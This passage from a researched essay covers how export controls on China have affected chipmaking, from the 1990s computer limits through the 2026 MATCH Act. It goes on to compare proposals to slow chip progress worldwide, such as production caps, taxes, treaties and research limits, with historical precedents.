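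Supporting several such projects, and accepting that most will fail, would probably speed up chip progress more than subsidising another fab, and it would cost much less. Governments would also need to be patient, because EUV took about ten years of laboratory work before companies would pay for it. The American government abandoned its agreement with Natcast after seven months.

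## Have export controls slowed China's chip industry, or the world's?

Governments can also slow chip progress. The largest deliberate attempt is the set of export controls that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have built up since 2019 to keep China from buying or making the most advanced chips. The controls are not meant to slow progress worldwide, and the same governments are paying for new fabs and research at home.

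### The limits of the 1990s

The US government tried something similar in the 1990s, when it limited exports of powerful computers that could help design weapons. Exporters needed a licence to sell countries such as China and Russia any computer above a threshold set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The government repeatedly raised the threshold because ordinary computers kept exceeding it.

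From January 1996, the threshold for the most sensitive buyers was 2,000 MTOPS. It rose to 28,000 in August 2000, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised it to 85,000, citing rapid advances in computing. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that it rose again a year later, to 190,000. Over six years, the threshold increased 95-fold, doubling about every eleven months.

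Buyers could also connect many weaker computers to do the work of one powerful machine. In December 2000, GAO concluded that this had made the controls ineffective and that MTOPS was an outdated measure.

Today's controls also cover chipmaking machines, which far fewer companies can supply. Exposing a wafer several times on an older lithography machine is the nearest equivalent to connecting weaker computers, but it costs more. The rules for finished chips still depend on performance thresholds, which can go out of date as the old ones did. In 2023 a revised threshold covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold to gamers.

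### From EUV machines to rented computing

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That year the US government put Huawei, which designs China's leading phone and AI chips, on its Entity List. Companies need a licence to supply American goods or technology to anyone on the list. In 2020 the US government extended the restriction to chips made abroad with American tools, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that September. The government added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the list in December.

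The rules of October 2022 went much further because they covered a whole country instead of named companies. They restricted sales of AI chips, as well as equipment and services for any Chinese fab working beyond certain thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, listed the thresholds in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They were 16 or 14 nm for processors with modern transistors, an 18 nm half-pitch (half the distance between repeated lines on the chip) for DRAM, and 128 layers for flash memory, which stores data when the power is off.

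Officials will normally refuse a licence for Chinese-owned fabs beyond these thresholds (a "presumption of denial"), but they judge foreign-owned fabs in China case by case. American citizens also need a licence to help an advanced Chinese fab, even if they bring no American equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies these rules on military grounds, including China's use of advanced computing to design nuclear weapons.

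Nvidia responded by designing chips just within the limits. The A800 and H800 calculated as fast as its best chips but exchanged data with one another more slowly. The government tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover both chips, and Nvidia then designed the slower H20.

The American rules would have achieved little if ASML and the Japanese toolmakers had kept selling. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. Its rules don't name China, but exports to 42 friendly countries and territories go through a simpler process. The Dutch government announced in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) that exports of the most advanced DUV machines would need a licence from September 2023.

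A year later the Dutch government added two older DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i. ASML (2024) called this a technical change, because it had already needed an American licence for those machines and would now apply to the Dutch government instead. The Government of the Netherlands said in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that it would assess each application separately, so the measure was "not an export ban".

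In December 2024 the US government restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) too. The controls still had a gap at the factories. A front company had placed orders for Huawei with TSMC, which unknowingly made more than two million processor dies, by an estimate from the think tank CSIS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore required factories and packaging companies to check more carefully whose chips they were making.

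Chinese companies could still rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to stop these rentals. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to any data centre in the world that will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned companies.

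The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports, or roughly 300 Blackwell chips, which fill little more than four racks. Data centres can't avoid the limit by splitting work between linked sites.

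The November rule also makes it harder for a factory to show that an unfamiliar customer's chip isn't restricted. Chip designers in countries that aren't among the United States' closer partners can no longer qualify as "authorized", which affects Israeli as well as Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The US has also loosened some controls. The Trump administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, although Nvidia has since stopped those sales.

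### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands and ships them directly to customers, so American law would not normally apply. The United States applies its export law to them through its foreign direct product rules, which cover a foreign-made product if its maker directly used certain American technology or software, if the factory used important equipment that came from such technology, or if the product contains a part from such a factory.

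The third situation, which the government added for chipmaking tools in December 2024, covers nearly all of them worldwide, because any modern machine contains chips and nearly every chip factory has some American equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tells exporters to presume that any chip came from a factory with at least one American tool. A cheap control chip inside a Japanese etching machine can therefore give the United States authority over the whole machine.

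Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains how the government limits this reach. One rule covers a short list of advanced tools going anywhere in China. Another covers a much longer list, but only for tools going to fabs that the government has named for their work on advanced chips.

Both rules largely exempt exports from allied countries that can control the equipment themselves, including the Netherlands and Japan. The exemption is a political choice that Washington could reverse. ASML would find it hard to defy an American order because it makes its EUV light sources in California.

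Allied rules on servicing chipmaking equipment are still weaker than American ones. American toolmakers may not repair or maintain equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even if they could no longer sell those machines there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

### What SMIC can make

SMIC has kept moving to denser processes without EUV. The research firm TechInsights found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022, and another in a Huawei phone in 2023. In late 2025 it found that a newer Huawei phone chip used a process between 7 nm and 5 nm, clearly less dense than TSMC's 5 nm.

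| Process | TSMC in volume | SMIC in volume | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2022 to 2023 | 4 to 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | not quite reached by late 2025 | more than 5 years |
| 3 nm | 2022 | no known date | at least 4 years, and growing |

The controls' effect is hard to see in the first three rows, since SMIC was about four years behind before anyone restricted it. If it had stayed four years behind, it would have made 5 nm chips in 2024 and 3 nm chips around the end of 2026. The controls may therefore have delayed its 5 nm chips by one to two years, and a longer delay is likely at 3 nm. In December 2020 Liang Mong-song, who led SMIC's research, wrote that its work on 5 and 3 nm was waiting for EUV machines.

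Volume is a bigger problem than density. SMIC has to expose the finest layers several times on DUV machines, and each extra exposure can introduce errors. People in the industry estimate that about 40% of SMIC's chips are usable, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. If a layer takes four exposures instead of one, and half as many chips work, SMIC needs eight times as many exposures for each good chip. The 40% figure comes from unnamed insiders and may not last, since yields on an established process usually improve.

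To make up for this, Chinese companies bought as many machines as they could while the sales were still legal. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Many of these machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, but companies can move them from older lines to advanced ones.

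More machines would let SMIC make more chips without making them much better. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, says Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. That may be too pessimistic, since few people expected SMIC to get past 7 nm with DUV. But each further step would take more exposures and probably lower the yield again.

The controls have done less to hold back flash memory. Flash makers stack layers instead of printing ever finer lines, so they don't need EUV. YMTC, China's main producer, was selling a 232-layer chip in late 2022, as early as any foreign rival. Its technology has stayed close to the frontier since the United States restricted its access to equipment.

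### Huawei's AI chips and their memory

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei makes differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. A few months later, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Its total includes chips built from dies TSMC had made for Huawei's front company, which probably explains part of the difference.

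Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Huawei's 910C chip contains two dies and has about 80% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, so 1.6 million dies would provide as much computing power as roughly 640,000 H100s. That is about 30% of the computing capacity Nvidia sold in the first quarter of 2025. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports tighter controls, estimated that Huawei's total output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output is growing much faster.

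High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may constrain Huawei more than processors do. SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the United States restricted them. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile would supply about 1.6 million chips. After that, Huawei would depend on memory made in China. SemiAnalysis expected China's CXMT to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 910Cs.

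Huawei is developing its own HBM for its newest chip, the Ascend 950. By Huawei's figures, the 950 performs about a thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as Nvidia's 2022 H100. Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. This uses more electricity, and SMIC still has to produce enough dies.

China's rising chip exports are poor evidence of progress at the leading edge. The country exported about $200 billion of integrated circuits in 2025, over a quarter more than in 2024. This total includes chips that Samsung and SK Hynix make in China, and most of the rest are ordinary memory and older types of processor. Export earnings for 2026 are even harder to interpret because memory prices have risen steeply.

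### How many years behind?

Estimates of China's lag range from about five to 15 years. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, estimated in 2024 that China was about five years behind in high-volume production of leading-edge processors. A few months later, Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said that without EUV China would be 10 to 15 years behind.

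The two estimates measure different things. The think tank compared the dates on which Chinese and foreign companies reached the same process, as in the table above. Fouquet estimated how far behind China would end up if it had to develop EUV by itself.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. One of the main obstacles was getting mirrors as precise as those Carl Zeiss makes for ASML.

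ASML delivered its first two experimental EUV machines in 2006, and TSMC began volume production with EUV 13 years later. If China needs half as long, because it knows the method works and can hire people who have done it before, it would begin volume production around 2031, twelve years after TSMC. That lag is within Fouquet's range, although ASML has an interest in making its machines seem hard to copy.

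A reasonable estimate of SMIC's lag behind TSMC at the end of 2026 is six to eight years. SMIC's best process falls between the 7 nm process that TSMC introduced in 2018 and the 5 nm process it introduced in 2020. But the lag is always largest just before a company reaches a new node. In early 2019, before the controls had any effect, SMIC's best process was still 28 nm, which was about eight years old. The controls' clearest achievement is therefore keeping China's output of AI chips small. A much longer technical lag is a forecast, and it depends on when China gets its EUV machine working.

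### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) to close the gap between American and allied export rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would ban sales to anyone in China of immersion DUV machines, which print through water. An amendment removed a similar ban on tools that etch at very low temperatures.

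The bill also names SMIC, Huawei, YMTC, CXMT and the contract chipmaker Hua Hong. Officials would normally refuse licences for equipment, spare parts or repairs for any factory that these companies or their affiliates own. Current rules mostly apply to one factory at a time. The sponsors say this lets a company buy machines for an older factory and move them to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

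Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. The Senate version allows up to 90 more days, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules directly to the foreign machines if further delay would seriously harm national security. A future president could not drop the controls without a new law.

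The bill is close to passing but isn't law. On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chip exports, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, but both houses still have to vote on this year's, and the White House can press for changes first.

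The Dutch government and the European Commission oppose the bill. Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, said in Beijing in November that he aimed to stop it from passing. The bill would let the US government decide what a Dutch company may sell, and ASML would lose up to $9 billion a year in Chinese sales. China has also adopted decrees that punish foreign companies that break contracts in order to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML might be unable to obey American and Chinese law at the same time. China could also retaliate by restricting raw materials.

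### Would a ban help Chinese toolmakers?

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. A Chinese fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to use a worse local machine. If it can't, the local toolmaker gains a customer and the money and practical experience it needs to improve.

ASML benefits if people believe this, but we can partly test it against China's spending. The state's main chip investment fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The amount grew by about 8% a year over the first five years and 11% a year over the next five, before adjusting for inflation. China was funding its own chip industry well before the controls, and its spending grew only a little faster afterwards.

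Spending on chipmaking equipment in China, including by foreign-owned fabs, followed a similar pattern. By the trade association SEMI's count, it more than doubled from $13.5 billion in 2019 to $29.6 billion in 2021, before the broad controls. It dipped to $28.3 billion in 2022, then rose by 75% to $49.6 billion in 2024. These figures don't give a clean before-and-after comparison, because the United States had already restricted Huawei and SMIC in the first period and buyers were stockpiling foreign machines in the second.

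The controls have had a clearer effect on where Chinese fabs buy their tools. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of tool sales rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Naura, the largest of them, doubled its sales between 2022 and 2024. But its sales had grown even faster before then, from 4 billion yuan in 2019 to almost 15 billion in 2022, so it is hard to say how much of its later growth the 2022 rules caused.

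Lithography offers evidence for both sides. China has a working EUV light source six years after losing access to ASML's EUV machines, while no one has confirmed that a Chinese immersion DUV machine is in regular production. That fits Dassen's argument, because Chinese fabs could still buy ASML's DUV machines. But China wanted both technologies whether or not ASML would sell them. A state institute completed an EUV research project in 2017, two years before the ban, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment has been trying to build advanced DUV machines since the early 2000s.

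Supporters of the MATCH Act reply that selling to China won't protect ASML for long. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market. FDD Action, a lobby group that backs the bill, calls DUV lithography the easiest chokepoint to control in China's AI supply chain.

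Both sides could be right. Suppose Chinese companies would make good DUV machines by 2034 if fabs could keep buying from ASML, and by 2031 if they couldn't. A ban would produce a rival three years sooner, as ASML warns, but Chinese fabs would get no new machines until 2031. The choice depends mainly on whether the next four years matter more than the years after them. People who expect AI to change the military balance before 2031 have good reason to support the ban, but those who expect a contest lasting decades have more reason to worry about creating a competitor.

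Ending repairs is riskier than ending sales. Lithography machines need constant adjustment and spare parts, so the installed machines would probably produce less. But Chinese engineers could then take some of the machines apart to learn how they work. One lithography specialist quoted by the Hindustan Times expects Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, to hire ASML's local staff and take machines apart for this purpose.

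### What the controls cost everyone else

The controls could slow progress on the world's best chips by taking customers, and therefore research money, away from the companies that develop them. In a 2020 study for the American chip industry's trade association, the consultancy BCG warned that losing all Chinese customers would cost American chip companies 37% of their revenue and lead them to cut research by at least 30%.

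Sales and research spending grew at leading chip companies outside China despite export controls. TSMC lost Huawei, its second-largest customer, in 2020, but its sales still grew by about 25% the next year because other companies took the capacity. Nvidia's research spending rose by three quarters in the two years after the October 2022 controls, and ASML's rose from 3.3 billion euros in 2022 to 4.3 billion in 2024. Fear of further controls also temporarily helped ASML, whose equipment sales to China nearly quadrupled over those two years as customers bought early.

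This is partly because the United States never cut off all sales, so BCG's worst case remains untested. The AI boom also replaced the lost customers, and without it the damage might have been greater. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found that American suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% after the government restricted one of their Chinese customers. The suppliers also became less profitable, hired fewer people, and did not find enough new customers elsewhere to make up for the loss.

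By the lag formula, a complete ban on equipment sales to China would leave chips roughly three and a half months behind after ten years, at most. Chinese fabs spent about $50 billion on equipment in 2024. If foreign companies supplied three quarters of that and put 14% of sales into research, as ASML does, losing those sales would remove about $5 billion of research a year, or 4% of the world total. The MATCH Act would take away only part of these sales, and toolmakers usually protect research when sales fall. Losing only ASML's $9 billion of sales to China would cause a delay of about four weeks, though it could be longer if ASML cut spending on a project that the next node depends on.

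The controls may also slow global progress by causing research to be duplicated. Thousands of Chinese engineers are now working out how to build machines that ASML already sells. If the controls have diverted 5% of the world's chip research from new ideas to copying old ones, progress will be a little over four months behind after a decade. The share is probably lower, because most of those engineers would otherwise have worked on catching up in some other way, and China was already funding such work before 2022.

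Chinese research can also help foreign companies. YMTC developed a way to make memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then bond the wafers together. South Korean newspapers reported in February 2025 that Samsung had licensed YMTC's patents for its own flash memory. If SMIC or Huawei finds a cheaper way to make chips without EUV, rivals elsewhere may adopt it too. More competition could also push ASML to improve its machines faster or charge less for them, but this is very unlikely to have happened yet, because ASML still has no rival in EUV.

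These effects on the best chips are small and partly cancel out. The MATCH Act could have a larger effect on how many ordinary chips the world makes. China produces about two thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and could not add much capacity without new DUV machines. CXMT is also one of the few companies that could ease the memory shortage. If the bill stops it from expanding, buyers everywhere will pay more for memory, including the American companies building AI data centres.

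## What would it take to slow chip progress worldwide?

Denying China machines and customers has hardly slowed progress in the world's best chips, because the companies that develop them are in the countries that impose the controls. To slow that progress, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to restrain their own companies, and China would have to hold back too. Several authors have proposed ways to do this, mostly in the hope of slowing AI. Most of their proposals would limit how many AI chips the world makes or how people use them, and only a few would stop the chips from getting better.

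### Could states do it?

Around 2012, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that governments could delay whole brain emulation by regulating fabs. An emulation is a hypothetical software copy of a human brain, which some people consider dangerous. It would need so much computing power that the power would have to be very cheap. Cheap computing depends on new generations of fabs, which only a few companies can afford to build. The essay was originally about emulation, but the argument also applies to any other software that needs as much computing.

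Governments could restrict either research or production. If research stopped, manufacturers could still cut some costs by improving their existing processes, but prices would soon level off. If research continued without large fabs, chips based on new ideas would reach customers only in small, expensive batches.

Branwen argues that regulation is unlikely to drive chipmaking into small or hidden plants the way it has driven drug production. Heroin and cocaine laboratories use simple methods that are about a century old, while a modern fab needs a vast clean building, tens of megawatts of power and machines from a handful of suppliers. Even if production did move to smaller plants, chips would cost more and improve more slowly, which would still serve the regulators' aim.

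According to the essay, nobody has ever seriously tried to stop Moore's law. Governments mostly subsidised chips, and the leading chipmaking countries fought no major war on their own soil. Today's export controls target particular countries, so the claim still holds for worldwide progress. Sixty years of steady improvement are therefore little guide to how the industry would cope with governments determined to slow it, and no reason to think those governments would succeed. Berglas, who had earlier proposed making it illegal to build faster processors, later decided that restricting hardware wouldn't work.

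Some early readers of the essay doubted that higher costs would stop progress, because rich customers could pay ten times as much and keep the industry going. Branwen answered that the most expensive Intel processor in one online shop cost about $1,050, which suggested that few people would pay much more. That answer is out of date, because AI companies now pay over $30,000 for a chip. A restriction that works only by raising prices would have to raise them a great deal before those companies stopped buying.

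### What the proposals would limit

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ calculations, somewhat less than leading models needed in 2025, and would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored data centre.

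Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also agree to cap the world's yearly production, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. Inside data centres, the coalition could limit how fast chips run or how quickly they exchange data. Training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does, so slow cables would prevent training but still let finished models run.

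The draft also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways of making them. Officials would either prohibit a line of research or allow it under monitoring. Scher and colleagues want this because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. A new manufacturing method also might not need the few large fabs that inspectors can watch. The treaty would therefore slow hardware progress itself, probably including progress in phones and ordinary computers, since their processors are made on the same process nodes.

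Two other papers from the institute don't call for limits on chip research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. Its research ban would cover AI algorithms, so engineers could keep designing better AI chips, although nobody could sell them until the pause ended. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) builds on the draft treaty but asks only for limits on AI training and research, tracking of new chips, and efforts to keep chipmaking concentrated. Chips could keep improving under those rules.

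Knaan Harpaz's *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026) also calls for a halt to production of new AI chips for data centres, enforced through controls on EUV machines. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a treaty among the countries that can make advanced chips. Its members would cap the computation used to train and run AI, and would deny high-end hardware to countries that didn't sign.

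In *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, Burns (2024) proposes limiting how densely manufacturers may pack transistors. Burns is concerned more with waste than with dangerous AI. Dense chips concentrate heat and need elaborate cooling, and the race to make them favours a few huge companies. A limit could save energy, cut costs and let in new competitors. Society would then aim for "computational sufficiency", meaning only as much computing as its problems require. Burns doesn't say what the limit should be or how to set it.

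The energy argument is weak. According to figures Burns cites, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, which Burns attributes to denser transistors. Under a limit on density, users would lose the power savings of new nodes and need more electricity for the same work than they would without it. They would save energy only if they did less computing.

A density limit would also do little to slow AI chips. Density is growing so slowly that after a ten-year freeze, chips would still be about half as dense as they would have been without it. Most of the growth in price-performance comes from other improvements, which designers could keep making.

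| Proposal | Quality of the best chips | Number of chips | Who gets them and how they use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Restricts research on AI chips and fabrication | Allows a yearly cap | Members only, mostly in monitored data centres |
| Production moratorium | No limit on chip research, but no new AI chips on sale | No new AI chips | Owners may keep their existing chips |
| Training limits with chip tracking | No limit | No limit | Limits on training, in monitored data centres |
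| Density limit | Limits transistors per area | No limit | No limit |

### Four ways to hold chips back

Governments could cap the number of chips made, tax them, limit the performance of each chip or restrict research.

| | How soon it would work | How to check it | Main ways round it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production cap | Within months | Inspect fabs, memory plants and packaging lines | Disguise AI chips as something else, or build fabs outside the treaty | AI companies and their customers |
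| Tax | Slowly while chips are scarce | Audit the few large sellers | Buy or rent chips in an untaxed country | Buyers and chip companies |
| Performance limit | With the next product | Buy chips and test them | Connect more chips | Buyers, through extra chips and electricity |
| Research limit | After about three years | Visit laboratories and interview staff | Work in secret, or under another name | Engineers and toolmakers first, then all chip buyers |

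A production cap would have the fastest effect, because a wafer spends only about three months in the fab. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year without a cap. If governments capped each year's additions at the amount added in the year before the cap, the world would have 64% of the uncapped capacity after one year and 35% after two. If they halted production completely, it would have 40% after one year and 16% after two.

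A cap on the number of chips would encourage manufacturers to put more silicon in each one. TSMC already plans packages with five times as many processor dies as a Blackwell chip, so such a cap could make individual chips improve faster. Governments could avoid this by capping total computing capacity instead. A company that doubled the speed of its chips could then sell only half as many and would have less reason to develop faster ones.

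Inspectors could confirm a shutdown more easily than a quota. Barnett and colleagues think the technology for verifying that a fab is closed is ready to use, since satellite images and electricity use would show whether it was running. They think inspections of working fabs are less ready. A fab that makes both phone and AI chips would use power whichever it was making, so inspectors would have to look at the products. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to be easy to recognise by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, though designers would have a reason to disguise them.

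A tax on AI chips would be the simplest measure to administer, because a handful of companies sell nearly all of them. But while chips are scarce, a moderate tax would hardly change how many TSMC makes. Either Nvidia would pay it out of its profits, or buyers would pay it and still take every chip. The tax would reduce production only once buyers wanted fewer chips than the fabs could make, or once chipmakers decided the next fab wasn't worth building.

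A fixed tax would also lose its effect as chips improved. If sellers passed it on in full, a 49% tax would cancel one year's growth in price-performance, and computing would stay one year behind from then on. To keep the price of computing from falling at all, governments would have to raise the tax to 122% in the second year and 231% in the third, when the tax on a $40,000 chip would be more than $90,000.

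Buyers could get round a performance limit by connecting more chips, as they did with the American computer controls of the 1990s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that today's export controls still can't detect this. If governments banned any chip faster than an H100, buyers would need two and a half H100s to match one Blackwell chip's capacity, and would pay about 76% more at 2025 prices. That would set price-performance back by roughly 17 months. This extra cost would grow as the permitted chip fell further behind what companies could have made, but manufacturers could still make the permitted chip cheaper.

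Limits on research would take the longest to work and have the most lasting effect on the best chips. TSMC has already planned new processes up to 2029, so chips would keep improving for about three years if companies could finish what they had started. Halving the world's chip research would put chips about four years behind after a decade, according to the lag formula. Stopping it completely would eventually add a year of delay every year.

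Such limits would be hard to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the relevant hardware companies employ about a million people, and suggest that monitoring companies would be cheaper than monitoring individuals. Developing new manufacturing processes requires test wafers and leading-edge machines, which inspectors could monitor at a few sites. But design work needs only computers, and AI agents can do some of it, so a company could prepare better designs in secret and manufacture them when the limit ended. Governments could make cheating less tempting by paying engineers to do other work. The draft treaty's precedent for this is a centre set up in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

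### The price floor of 1986

Governments have restricted chip supply before, though to raise prices rather than to slow progress. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) describes how this happened. In 1985 the memory market collapsed, and most American companies stopped making DRAM. Of those that sold it to other companies, only Texas Instruments and Micron continued. From early 1984 to mid-1985, the price of a 64-kilobit chip fell from about $3 to $0.75, and that of a 256-kilobit chip from $31 to $3, according to Irwin's longer account. American producers accused their Japanese rivals of selling below cost.

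In the 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop such sales and to help foreign companies win 20% of its chip market. The US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter. Japan's industry ministry told companies to make fewer chips, but it could not legally force them to, and they were slow to comply. In April 1987 President Reagan punished Japan with 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of its goods.

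Demand then recovered, and memory prices soared. American computer makers told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the agreement had worsened shortages and helped their Japanese and South Korean competitors. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) explains that Japanese computer makers gained because the minimum price didn't apply inside Japan, so they paid less for memory than their foreign rivals did. Japanese companies also made about 90% of the memory chips, so they collected most of the extra profit. They reportedly earned $1.2 billion in 1988 on one-megabit chips alone, and Irwin notes that they could spend it on research.

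The agreement may not have caused the whole shortage. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, argued at the time that the production lines in use in 1988 dated from 1985 and 1986, when manufacturers were losing money, and that worried customers were placing duplicate orders. An ordinary investment cycle would have produced a shortage at about that time. Park (2009), in *An empirical evaluation of the 1986 Semiconductor Trade Arrangement*, estimates that Japanese companies' margins on one-megabit chips were far above the most profitable level for companies still learning to make them more cheaply. This suggests that the agreement did restrict supply, although a shortage alone would also have raised margins.

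South Korean companies were not part of the 1986 U.S.–Japan agreement, and high prices helped them enter the market sooner. Japan's share of DRAM sales fell from 75% in 1987 to 20% in 2001, according to *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, an online encyclopedia entry, though much else changed in those years. Companies also found ways around the rules. Motorola bought unfinished chips from Toshiba, assembled them in Malaysia and imported them under its own name to avoid American duties.

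Computer makers did not oppose the agreement in 1986, but once prices rose, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and others formed a lobby group, and in 1991 the two governments dropped the minimum prices. A worldwide cap on AI chips would face richer opponents, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It could also make chipmakers more profitable and give them more money for research, as the 1986 agreement did. Governments could prevent this by auctioning the right to make chips and keeping the proceeds.

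### Why countries might refuse

A government that limited its own chips would want proof that its rivals were doing the same. Barnett expects the hardest cases to be military data centres, which no country wants foreigners to inspect. The best precedent is START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, which let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's weapons sites even though neither side trusted the other. New chips should be easier to track than those already sold, because they come from only a few fabs.

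Checking what the chips do is harder. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. The tools a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters inside the chips, are the least developed.

If one country broke a worldwide freeze on chip progress and kept improving price-performance by 49% a year, it would get 3.3 times as much computing per dollar as other countries after three years and 7.3 times as much after five. But no country can do this alone today. The United States, for example, would need Dutch lithography machines, German mirrors, Taiwanese fabs and Korean memory. Any of those suppliers could stop the United States by refusing to sell, if it was willing to face American pressure.

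China is trying to build a complete chip supply chain of its own, so its cooperation would be essential. *Slowing Moore's Law* considers that cooperation unlikely because the Chinese government depends on economic growth, large companies would lobby against limits, and officials may see a treaty as another Western attempt to hold China back. Knaan Harpaz thinks China could be persuaded because it is behind, and a freeze would stop the gap from widening. China has also joined treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer.

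This disagreement depends on what the Chinese government expects to happen without a treaty. If it expects to fall further behind, a freeze is attractive. But it is spending heavily on its own EUV machine, which suggests that it expects to catch up, and a freeze would take away what it is paying for. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead under a freeze, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

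The harm from a limit would depend on how many kinds of chip it covered. Knaan Harpaz accepts that a halt to new data-centre chips would disrupt medical imaging, weather forecasting and scientific research, and would cost trillions of dollars. Existing chips would keep working, so hospitals would mainly lose future improvements. A cap on AI chips alone might even help phone and PC buyers, because manufacturers could go back to making more ordinary memory.

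A limit on fabs, transistor density or manufacturing research would have the opposite effect. Branwen compares such a slowdown to a minimum price for computing, which would be hardest on cheap devices and poorer countries. He also warns that slower economic growth causes deaths. Some of the essay's early readers added that better computers help researchers find new medicines.

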